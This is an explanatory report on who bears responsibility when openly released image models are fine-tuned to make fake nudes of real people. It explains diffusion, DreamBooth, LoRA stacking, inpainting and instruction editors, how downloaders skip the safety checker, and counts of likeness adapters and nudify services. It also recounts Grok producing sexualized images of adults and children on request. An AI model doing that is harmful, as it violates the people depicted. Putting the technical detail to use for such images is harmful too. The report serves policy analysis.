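# Accountability for harmful fine-tunes of openly released image models

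## What is an open-weight image model, and who stands between its release and a fake nude?

An open-weight image model is an image generator whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most generate images from a written description, and some edit a photograph the user supplies. Artists, researchers and hobbyists have built a great deal on these models since 2022, but other people have adapted them to make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such images are one form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and those that depict children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dispute over accountability is about how much responsibility for these images stays with the releaser, the developer that first publishes a model's weights, and how much falls on the people who later modify, host, sell or use the model.

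### What publishing the weights gives away

The usual kind of image model, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the description remains. Its weights are numbers that determine what happens at each step. During training, software works through a vast collection of captioned pictures and keeps adjusting these numbers to improve the results. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-weight image model, had about a billion weights, which fit in a file of a few gigabytes. Anyone who has that file and the public code that reads it has the whole working model and can train it further on their own pictures. The result is called a fine-tune, and the general model underneath is called the base model. A fine-tune is often shared as a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter.

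OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the weights, so people could use the model only through OpenAI's own service, and the company could restrict how they used it. OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked finished pictures, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that researchers later got some sexual content past these controls, but say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully and at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

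A releaser gives up nearly all of this. It cannot watch what people do with their copies, suspend anyone for breaking its rules, or take the copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last point with two of OpenAI's language models. After outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Releasing the weights causes both this loss of control and the benefits of openness. Following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access,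 easier customization, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use.

The removal of one image model has already tested the claim about recall. In August 2024 Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed an old, lightly filtered version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researchers had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. The file is back on Hugging Face as Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival re-upload for testing and other technical purposes. Its hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matches that of Runway's original.

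A releaser can still get indirect signs of misuse by inspecting the fine-tunes that people post publicly, embedding watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a model's descendants, and studying abuse of comparable closed services. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends such methods but says they do not close the gap in visibility. They can reveal a pattern of misuse but seldom identify a particular user.

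A company that keeps its model's weights can control how the model is used, but it may not use that control. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it produced thousands of sexualized images of adults and children. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. A closed model can therefore do this harm too, but xAI could have changed Grok's behaviour for every user at once, which the releaser of a downloaded model cannot do.

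### Why a filter beside the weights does not bind a downloader

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter. Its announcement of 22 August 2022, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a "Safety Classifier" included in the software by default, with parameters that "can be readily adjusted". This safety checker is a second model that runs after the generator has produced a picture. It compares the picture with a fixed set of sexual concepts, and the software removes the picture if it matches. DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 4*, a hosting company's copy of the official model card, describes this comparison. The checker has its own weights, stored in a separate folder on CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the download page of the university group that worked on the model.

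On a downloader's computer, the checker runs only if the downloader's software calls it, and the generator produces the same images without it. DALL-E 2's filter ran on OpenAI's machines, so users had no copy to edit. Because downloaders can run an open-weight model without its output filter, Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models, although they consider them very valuable to release alongside the weights.

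According to the announcement, the checker would remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". This helps users who do not want to see nudity, but it does not protect the person depicted when the user wants a nude image. For that situation Stability AI had only its licence, which made users responsible for ethical and lawful use and had to accompany every copy. Kamachee and colleagues judge such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model.

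### From face-swaps to open video models

Fake nudes are older than generative AI, but they used to take time and skill with image-editing software. In December 2017, Reddit users used a face-swap model to make dozens of nude pictures of famous women. Reddit banned their forum in February 2018, and many members moved to a dedicated site. By 2019, an "undressing" app had more than 95,000 active users. Its makers had trained it only on images of women, and it could not do the same to photos of men. Ding and colleagues describe the models of this period as small, uneven in quality, and often made by independent programmers.

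Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a general model made for art and illustration. It could run on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). The weights had leaked before the official release, and ActuIA, a French trade publication, reported that users of the forum 4chan were already making nude images with them. Early misuse centred on celebrities. Personalization methods such as DreamBooth, which teach a model one person's appearance from a handful of photos, appeared that autumn and made a private individual with a few pictures online as easy a target as a celebrity.

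More capable open models followed, including Flux, a family of open-weight image models that came out in 2024. By late 2025 the same pattern had reached video. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models and found that Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led by a wide margin in sexual content on the model-sharing site Civitai, while Stable Video Diffusion came up somewhat more often in the sexual Reddit forums they searched. Open models that edit a supplied photo have also spread, and they are no easier to withdraw. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that Microsoft took down a family of image models that included an editor, but copies converted by third parties stayed online. The post is unsigned, so it is weak evidence.

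### Who can see what, and who can stop it

An invented case shows what each party in the chain knows and controls. A nonprofit compiles a dataset of captioned web pictures, some of them pornographic. A company called Alder trains an image model on the dataset and publishes the weights on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users share and download models. A hobbyist fine-tunes Alder's model to draw nudity and uploads the result. The operator of a nudify app, a service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, downloads the fine-tune and charges customers to use it. Daniel, a customer, uploads a holiday photo of his former colleague Maya and sends the fake nude to people at her old office.

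LAION, the German nonprofit whose dataset was used to train Stable Diffusion, can inspect its dataset but does not know who will train on it, and can correct it only for future users. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to suspected CSAM, and reissued it eight months later with more than 2,000 links removed. Models already trained on the old version kept working as before.

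Alder knows its training data and test results. Until release, it has complete control over the model and decides what to filter, what protections to build in and whether to publish at all. Afterwards it can look at public fine-tunes, as anyone can, but it will never see Daniel's request. The hub sees each upload, with its name and description, and can delete it from its own pages but not from anyone's computer. The hobbyist knows which pictures went into the fine-tune and what they were for. Once the fine-tune is on the hub, the hobbyist can't control it, just as Alder can't control the released base model, and other modifiers may rework it and upload it again. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hubs the "critical bottlenecks" of this chain.

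The app operator is the only business in the chain that handles Maya's photo, and it could refuse the job. Daniel knows who she is and that she did not consent, but he probably doesn't know what Alder is. Maya has had no say in any of this. She may never see the finished picture, and if she does, she has to trace it back to the people behind it.

Tracing a nudify app back to its model is also hard in real cases. The apps advertise that they use AI without naming the model, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had connected apps to models. In a complaint against the operators of a group of nudify sites, the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) alleged that the sites exploited open-source image models. The City Attorney added, in a passage quoted by KQED, that early releases and pornographic fine-tunes keep circulating after the creators add safeguards to newer versions. But Government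 Technology reported that Karun Tilak, the deputy city attorney, said it was not entirely clear which programs the sites used and thought older versions of models like Stable Diffusion could probably produce such images. Some apps may not be built on a general-purpose release at all. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudify programs built on open face-swap tools, many of which had no purpose other than nudifying.

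The chain is also narrower than the business around it. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into eleven kinds with five roles:

| Role | Technologies | A documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, interfaces such as apps and chatbots | Grok's undressed images, December 2025 |
| Distribution | Social networks, dedicated sites and other channels | Grok posted its images directly into replies on X |
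| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake-making communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general urged search engines to steer users away from such tools |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms (including model hubs), critical service providers | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites in one audit |
| Monetization | Payment processors | The 47 attorneys general asked card and payment companies to cut off sellers |

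The releaser holds one of the eleven roles on the map. The map doesn't weight those roles, so the releaser's share of responsibility isn't necessarily one eleventh. The map also shows that several companies well downstream of Alder could disrupt the app's business without touching a model.

### Four meanings of accountability

Calling Alder accountable for Maya's picture might mean, first, that its release helped cause the picture, which otherwise would not exist or would have been harder to make. This is a question of fact, and the answer could be yes even if Alder did nothing wrong. For any single picture, it may be impossible to establish, because the app conceals its base model.

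Besides a causal link, moral responsibility depends on what Alder knew or should have foreseen and what it could reasonably have done. The length of the chain makes this harder to judge. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had identified in computing. Two fit this case closely: "many hands", the difficulty of assigning blame for an outcome that many people produced, and ownership without liability, where a software company keeps its rights in a product but disclaims the consequences through its terms of use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a resulting habit in which each actor answers only for the component it directly controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent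 harm. By those measures, Daniel has complete knowledge and Alder only general knowledge, but Alder made a decision that affects every later user.

Legal liability is narrower still, and depends on whether a rule in force lets a court or regulator impose a penalty or award damages. A party can contribute to a harm without being liable for it. San Francisco described open models as playing a part in its complaint, but it sued the people who ran the websites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* reports that ten of those sites were offline or unreachable from California by the time it was published.

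The remaining sense is a duty to prevent harm or put it right, which can apply before anyone has done wrong. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, which settles in advance who is in charge, from backward-looking responsibility, which identifies and sanctions misconduct. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible responses to a harm into stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it. Alder can do a lot to prevent harm before it releases the model, but little afterwards. It can do almost nothing to stop Daniel or retrieve the picture. It could still compensate Maya, because paying her would not require control over any copy of the model.

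## How does fine-tuning turn a general image model into a tool for depicting a real person?

In the hypothetical case, Alder spent heavily to train its model, and a hobbyist then used a comparatively small set of pictures to give the model a new ability. This is possible because a diffusion model learns everything by repeating one exercise many times.

### How the model makes a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out the form of the exercise that Stable Diffusion and many later models build on. The training software takes a real picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

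xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

In their experiments, the step number t runs from 1 to 1,000 and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture fades until only noise remains. The model estimates the noise from the mixture xₜ and the step number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added. A good estimate requires some knowledge of what pictures usually look like, which the weights gradually come to encode. When the finished model makes a picture, each denoising step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.

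Those early models took no written instructions. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, added them through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the description into numbers, and at every denoising step the model adjusts each part of the emerging picture using the words most relevant to it. Rombach and colleagues also moved the denoising from full-size pictures to a compressed version, which a separate network expands at the end. Training the most powerful earlier models often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time, and compression reduced the computation needed for both training and use.

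Fine-tuning takes a trained model and trains it further on a new set of pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better images of livestock and fine-tunes the model on photos of cows. The model doesn't have to relearn what grass or daylight looks like. The procedure is the same if the new pictures all show one person.

### Teaching the model one subject

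General image models are better at depicting categories than individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that, in earlier tests, Stable Diffusion models readily produced sexual images but were less effective at depicting specific named people without further fine-tuning. A longer description does not help much. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) gave two general models a detailed description of a particular yellow alarm clock. The models drew yellow alarm clocks in the right style but struggled to reproduce the large number three on the clock's face.

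The DreamBooth method needs only three to five photos of the subject. Each photo gets a caption that pairs a rare string of characters with an ordinary noun, such as "dog". The string means almost nothing to the model before fine-tuning, so training can tie it to this one dog, while the noun connects the dog to what the model has already learned about dogs in general. Without a further precaution, every dog the model draws begins to resemble the one in the photos. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues also train the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated before fine-tuning.

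One of their experiments indicates how much of the result comes from the base model. They fine-tuned Google's Imagen on five subjects, using the right noun for the subject, a wrong noun or no noun, and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the real subject. The right noun scored 0.744, a wrong one 0.454 and none 0.303. By the same measure, real photos scored 0.774 on the full set of 30 subjects. When the wrong noun for a backpack was "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical. With the right noun, a model given four frontal photos of a cat could draw the cat from behind, and another could dress a dog in outfits it had never worn. In both cases, the base model supplied everything except the animal's markings, which came from the photos.

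All 30 subjects were objects or pets, so the scores can't be applied to human faces. The same method works on faces, though, and ordinary photos are enough to teach the model one. The model generates whatever the photos do not show, so the person fine-tuning it needs no intimate photo of anyone. In a short note on societal impact, which does not mention sexual images, Ruiz and colleagues acknowledged that malicious parties might use such images to mislead viewers. They called this a common issue with generative models and left it to future research.

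### Why the files are so small

Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likenesses by changing every layer of the model, which produces another full-size model for each subject. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and people later applied it to image models. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that the modifier wants to change, LoRA computes

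W′ = W + BA

and trains only B and A, leaving W frozen. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same dimensions as W. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the base model. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the change can be. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a single task takes only a simple change, even when the model is huge. For the language model GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288.

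A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, a size that occurs in the original Stable Diffusion, has 1,638,400 parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 parameters each, for a total of 40,960, or 2.5% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this total as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. The whole adapter can be an even smaller fraction of the model, because a modifier may leave many matrices unchanged. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced what they had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

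An adapter for an image model is easy to send in a chat, post on several sites at once or collect by the hundred. Recipients also need the base model, but they only have to download it once. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai were LoRA adapters, which they say people can make with as few as 20 photos.

An adapter can't generate images without a base model, but a hub can offer an adapter for a person's likeness without hosting that model. The file the releaser published can also stay unchanged each time someone misuses the model.

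### Stacking and merging adapters

Because an adapter is just a sum added to the weights, a user can load two at once:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that mix several adapters in this way to combine what each has learned. An illustrator might use one adapter for a recurring character and another for a watercolour style. A user can combine an adapter for a real person's likeness with one for sexual content in the same way. A moderator who reviews these two adapters separately may find each permissible, because the first may have produced only portraits and the second may depict nobody in particular. The combination may exist only on the user's own computer.

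In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty police face when they seize a device with several models on it, none of which is by itself a generator of abuse imagery, and have to work out which of them contributed to the capability. Combinations don't always work well, because adapters may change the same weights in conflicting ways. In benchmarks that Mai and colleagues cite, picture quality fell as the number of requested concepts rose, although depicting a real person nude combines only two concepts, the person's likeness and nudity.

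A modifier can also merge an adapter into the base model and share the result as one full-size file. Hu and colleagues note that anyone with the adapter can undo this by subtracting BA. Someone with only the merged file and the original base model can still calculate the total change. But if several adapters were merged, the total does not identify them, because many different sets of changes can produce the same total. Merging can therefore hide each modifier's contribution. Researchers are developing fingerprints that link a modified model to its parent, but Mai and colleagues consider these methods to be at an early stage and report that an earlier kind was easy to circumvent.

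### Editing a photo without a likeness adapter

A user who has a photo of the person may not need to teach the model that person's face. In inpainting, the user marks part of a picture, and the model fills that part to match its surroundings and leaves the rest unchanged. Rombach and colleagues presented inpainting as one use of their model in 2021, and people commonly use it to remove a stranger from a holiday photo or replace a background.

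In their study of fake sexual images on the forum 4chan, Cui and colleagues separate "undress" pictures, which alter the clothing in an authentic photograph, from entirely generated scenes. The face in an undress picture is usually the real one. So much of the image is authentic that the commercial detector they used often classified such pictures as real, and they had to train a second detector to find them. Because the photo supplies the person's likeness, no likeness adapter is needed. The model only has to draw a nude body, and according to Cui and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion can do this from a single photograph. In the invented case, Daniel's one holiday photo of Maya could therefore be enough, even though the hobbyist's fine-tune was never trained on images of her.

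Newer editors don't require the user to mark anything. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained a model to follow written instructions. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) credits them with the first study to do so and gives "Remove the hat" as an example of an instruction. The model learned from examples generated with GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, and it edits a photo in seconds without fine-tuning on that photo.

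These early editors tended to lose a person's appearance over several rounds of changes. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), an editor from the German company Black Forest Labs, reduces the problem by placing the encoded photo and the emerging picture in a single sequence, so the model can draw on the photo throughout denoising. In one demonstration, it removes an object covering part of a woman's face, moves her to the streets of Freiburg and then makes it snow, and she stays recognisable throughout. Batifol and colleagues note that this kind of design allows personalization without fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter. The editor takes the person's appearance from a picture supplied when it is used, so it can get a result similar to DreamBooth's without changing the weights.

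*EditJev* (2026) puts the image editors Qwen-Image-Edit at 20 billion parameters and HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct at 80 billion, compared with about a billion for the first Stable Diffusion. The larger models are slower and more expensive to run. Some editors do not use diffusion (*Instruction-based Image Editing*, 2026), so a rule that named only diffusion models or LoRA files would miss them. Open video models can also animate a single photo. Cui and colleagues think the move to single-photo methods helps explain why abusers now target private individuals so often, since likeness adapters were better suited to celebrities with many pictures online.

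A model that can keep a face recognisable cannot necessarily generate nude images of that person. Batifol and colleagues report that they used filtering and adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberate attempts at misuse, to prevent Kontext from making NCII and CSAM. If these measures work, anyone who wants to make such images with Kontext has to modify it first, which may still be possible. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of the video model's training data, but Cui and colleagues note that people can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content.

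### Sorting the contributions

The parties contribute different things depending on the method:

| Method | Base model | Fine-tune or adapter | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness adapter on a model that already draws nudity | General picture-making, bodies, nudity | The person's likeness | The choice of person and the request |
| Likeness adapter stacked with a sexual one | General picture-making | Likeness from one, sexual content from the other | The decision to combine them, and the request |
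| Inpainting | The ability to fill a gap convincingly, sometimes nudity | Nudity, if the base model lacks it | The photo, which carries the likeness, and the request |
| Instruction-based editor without working safeguards | Everything except the person's identity | Nothing | The photo and the request |

The base model and the user contribute in every row. The modifier's contribution varies most, from both the likeness and the sexual content to nothing. When the modifier contributes nothing, the releaser and the user may be the only parties who shaped the capability.

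Parameter counts are not a guide to these shares. An adapter with 2.5% as many parameters as the matrix it changes may contain the only thing that makes an image depict Maya. Percentages probably don't make sense here at all. Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a combined ability depends multiplicatively on its component abilities, so if one is close to zero, the combination is too. When both parts are necessary, asking which produced more of the image is like asking whether the length or the width of a field produces more of its area. Mai and colleagues treat how to measure contributions across a base model and its adapters as an open problem.

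They also mention a proposal that doesn't use percentages. Liability for a fine-tuned model would depend on whether the fine-tune introduced a harmful capability that the base model lacked. This test gives a clear answer when someone teaches nudity to a model that could not draw it. The answer is less clear when someone adds a likeness adapter to a model that could already draw nudity, because it depends on how broadly the capability is defined. The base model could already make sexual images, but it could not make them of Maya until the adapter was added. The test can't be applied to an image editor that could already undress people when it was released, because there is no fine-tune to assess.

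Nearly all of what a base model contributes to a harmful image would also go into a harmless portrait, so the size of that contribution is little evidence of fault. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, observe that people can build harmful systems on general-purpose models that nobody tuned for harm. A useful image model almost has to be able to render bodies, light and faces, but a releaser can try to leave out the narrower abilities to generate nudity and to apply it to a photo of a real person. Kamachee and colleagues criticize developers over this choice, arguing that those who release capable video models without suitable data curation or safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm that they could have reduced.

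## How many such fine-tunes and apps are there, and which base models do they use?

How foreseeable this harm is depends partly on how often people adapt released models in this way and which models they choose. Nobody can count the fine-tunes that people keep on their own computers, so researchers have counted public uploads, mostly on Civitai. Others have counted the apps and websites that sell fake nudes. The uploads are much better evidence of which base models people use. Uploaders, unlike the operators of nudify apps, have a reason to name the base model, because an adapter is useless to someone who doesn't know which one it fits.

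### Likeness models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. They treated all of them as deepfake models, because in an initial check nearly every model with the tag was meant to make photorealistic pictures of a real person.

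The tag shows that a model reproduces a person's likeness, but not whether it was meant for sexual images. About 14.5% of the models also had a suggestive tag, but well under 1% had an explicit one. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels, and some hinted at sexual use in their descriptions instead. The share of models meant for sexual images is probably well above the share with explicit tags, but the labels aren't enough to show how far above. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which announced the study, described such models as "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women", a stronger claim than the tags support. However, users can still combine a likeness adapter that has no sexual content with one that does.

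The download total doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or how many images they made, because one person may download dozens of adapters and each can produce any number of images or none. A single account had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. Not all the people depicted were celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

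The often-quoted figure that 96% of the models target women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, after dropping rarely downloaded ones. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people appeared to be women, judging by their names. In the larger "Celebrity" collection, the researchers checked only the hundred most downloaded models. Of these, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

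Hawkins and colleagues' figures for how easy it is to make such a model are also second-hand. The minimum of 20 photos comes from Civitai's guidance and from uploaders' descriptions, some of which mention around 200. The figure of 15 minutes comes from a YouTube tutorial. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not train a model or generate images, so they did not test how good a likeness so little material produces.

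Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, covered almost the same two years but collected data on all 231,252 models and 40.6 million images on Civitai. Only 9,948 of the models could generate pictures by themselves, and the other 221,304 were adapters. They estimated that about 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitate particular people, which is close to the count from the "Celebrity" tag. Both studies relied on Civitai's own records, so both could miss real people whom uploaders didn't label.

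The evidence from images is rougher. The share of images that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Those ratings cover revealing clothing and violence as well as nudity, so not all of these images were necessarily pornographic. Civitai rated the images partly with automatic classifiers, and Wagner and Cetinic note that such classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than those of men. Many of the images also don't depict real people, since about 30% of the models were tagged "anime". The trend is good evidence that the site's content was becoming more sexual, but it doesn't measure how much of that content was NCII.

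These totals leave out private work. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that people used its site to train 446,000 LoRA adapters in 2024, about twice as many as Wagner and Cetinic found published there over two years. Some of the difference must be failed attempts and discarded drafts, but many working adapters were probably never published. The totals also may not match what is available now. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable real people, and other users then saved thousands of them and re-uploaded them elsewhere.

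### Stable Diffusion and Flux

These uploads build directly on open-weight models, of which Stable Diffusion and Flux are the two best-known families. In the hand-labelled sample, 810 of 10,991 Stable Diffusion models (7%) depicted identifiable people, compared with 1,271 of 4,358 Flux models (29%).

Flux had been available for only five months when the study period ended, but its likeness adapters on Civitai had about 722,000 downloads, nearly as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion's. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month of Flux's release, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better picture quality and cheaper customization. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they did not test it against others, such as growth in the site's audience.

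These percentages come from a sample of 1,884 likeness adapters from Civitai, compared with more than 34,000 models under the site's "Celebrity" tag. The sample is smaller because it excludes unpopular models and any whose name didn't mention the base model. If Flux users named the base model in their titles more often than Stable Diffusion users did, the sample would overstate Flux's share. It shows that people used both families heavily for likenesses, but not exactly how the 34,000 models divide between them.

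Only 257 models in the sample advertised both a real person's likeness and sexual content, mostly because they depicted adult film performers. Models whose titles advertised sexual content, whether or not they depicted a real person, were a small share of uploads but a larger share of use. On Hugging Face, they accounted for about 9% of monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion variants and 13% for Flux. Hugging Face hosted just under 200 likeness models, far fewer than Civitai.

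### Why Wan stood out among video models

To compare video generators, Kamachee and colleagues in October 2025 listed the ten families of general-purpose models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They searched for each family's name in three general and three sexual Reddit forums, among the models on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai models. On Civitai, they searched with the sexual-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual results. They also counted the videos on Civitai that listed each model.

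They then calculated each family's share of all the sexual results and its share of all the other results. If people used a model for sexual content no more than they used its rivals, the two shares would be about equal. Kamachee and colleagues singled out four families:

| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% of sexual, 16% of other | 62% of sexual, 41% of other | 94% of sexual, 91% of other |
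| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% of sexual, 24% of other | 8% of sexual, 9% of other | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% of sexual, 9% of other | 16% of sexual, 24% of other | 5% of sexual, 3% of other |
| LTX-Video | Under 1% of sexual, 11% of other | 6% of sexual, 3% of other | 1% of sexual, 6% of other |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so the first figure is weak evidence that Wan is particularly suited to sexual content. The Reddit posts and the model listings are better evidence of a sexual skew. In the Reddit forums, Wan's share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the other results.

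A search result may be a question or a complaint about the model, though, rather than a video. Kamachee and colleagues also assume that sexual content in general is a fair proxy for NCII, which is plausible but unproven, since most people who generate pornography may never depict anyone real. A footnote gives lower ratios for Reddit than the main results do, 1.39 instead of 2.54 for Wan and 1.04 instead of 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion. Wan ranks higher in both sets, but Stable Video Diffusion shows little skew if the footnote is right.

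The study covered ten model families, all open-weight, so it could not have ranked a closed model first. As a check, Kamachee and colleagues also ran the Reddit searches for Grok's video generator, which accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions. They finished collecting data before users began digitally undressing people with Grok on X in late December 2025.

### What child-protection organisations count

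The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child abuse material online and has it removed. In January 2026 it reported that it had discovered 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Many of the videos depicted real, recognisable children. A percentage that large is possible only when the starting number is very small. If the foundation had found ten such videos in 2024, the same rise would mean about 2,650 in 2025. The figure covers only the videos its analysts found, and it doesn't show which models people used to make them.

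In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These are counts of reports, not images, and they include other kinds of exploitation, such as AI-written guides to grooming. More reporting by companies and the public could account for part of the increase.

### How nudify services work and charge

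Most people who want a fake nude can make one without knowing what an adapter is. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudification websites and found that an ordinary visitor could easily locate the undressing features.

The most recent broad survey of such sites is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Between December 2025 and March 2026, researchers found 181 websites that could turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a nude image or video. Together the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. Most offered a few free images, then charged for more through credits or a subscription, with prices as low as $1 an image. Many displayed the logos of familiar payment companies but routed the money through cryptocurrency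 intermediaries. Some sites, and most of the bots on the messaging service Telegram, accepted Telegram's own currency, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

There are fewer businesses than sites, because groups of connected operators ran many of the sites on shared hosting. The visitor figure doesn't measure customers, and it may count a person who tries several sites more than once. The researchers also included face-swap tools, video generators and photo editors that were built for other purposes but lacked safeguards, which makes the total larger than a count of dedicated nudify sites would be. However, they searched only the open web through ordinary search engines, and they think the whole trade is considerably bigger. Kamachee and colleagues cite an earlier count by the research company Graphika, which found 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September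 2023. The two samples are too different to calculate a growth rate.

### Why the app-store totals differ so widely

In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group, published three counts of apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The January count is in *Broken Promises*, the April count in *Dangerous by Design*, and the October count in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*. The download and revenue figures all come from AppMagic, a company that tracks the app market.

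| Month (2026) | Apps counted | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

Revenue in October was 32 times the April figure. Spending on fake nudes can't have grown that much in six months, and the totals don't measure it anyway. They include everything an app has earned from all its features, so a single popular photo editor can add more to them than dozens of small apps. The researchers also searched more widely in October, using fourteen terms instead of seven and testing the first fifteen results for each instead of the first ten. Several of the October terms describe ordinary photo and video tools. They ran these tests from accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy, using AI-generated photos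 of women who don't exist.

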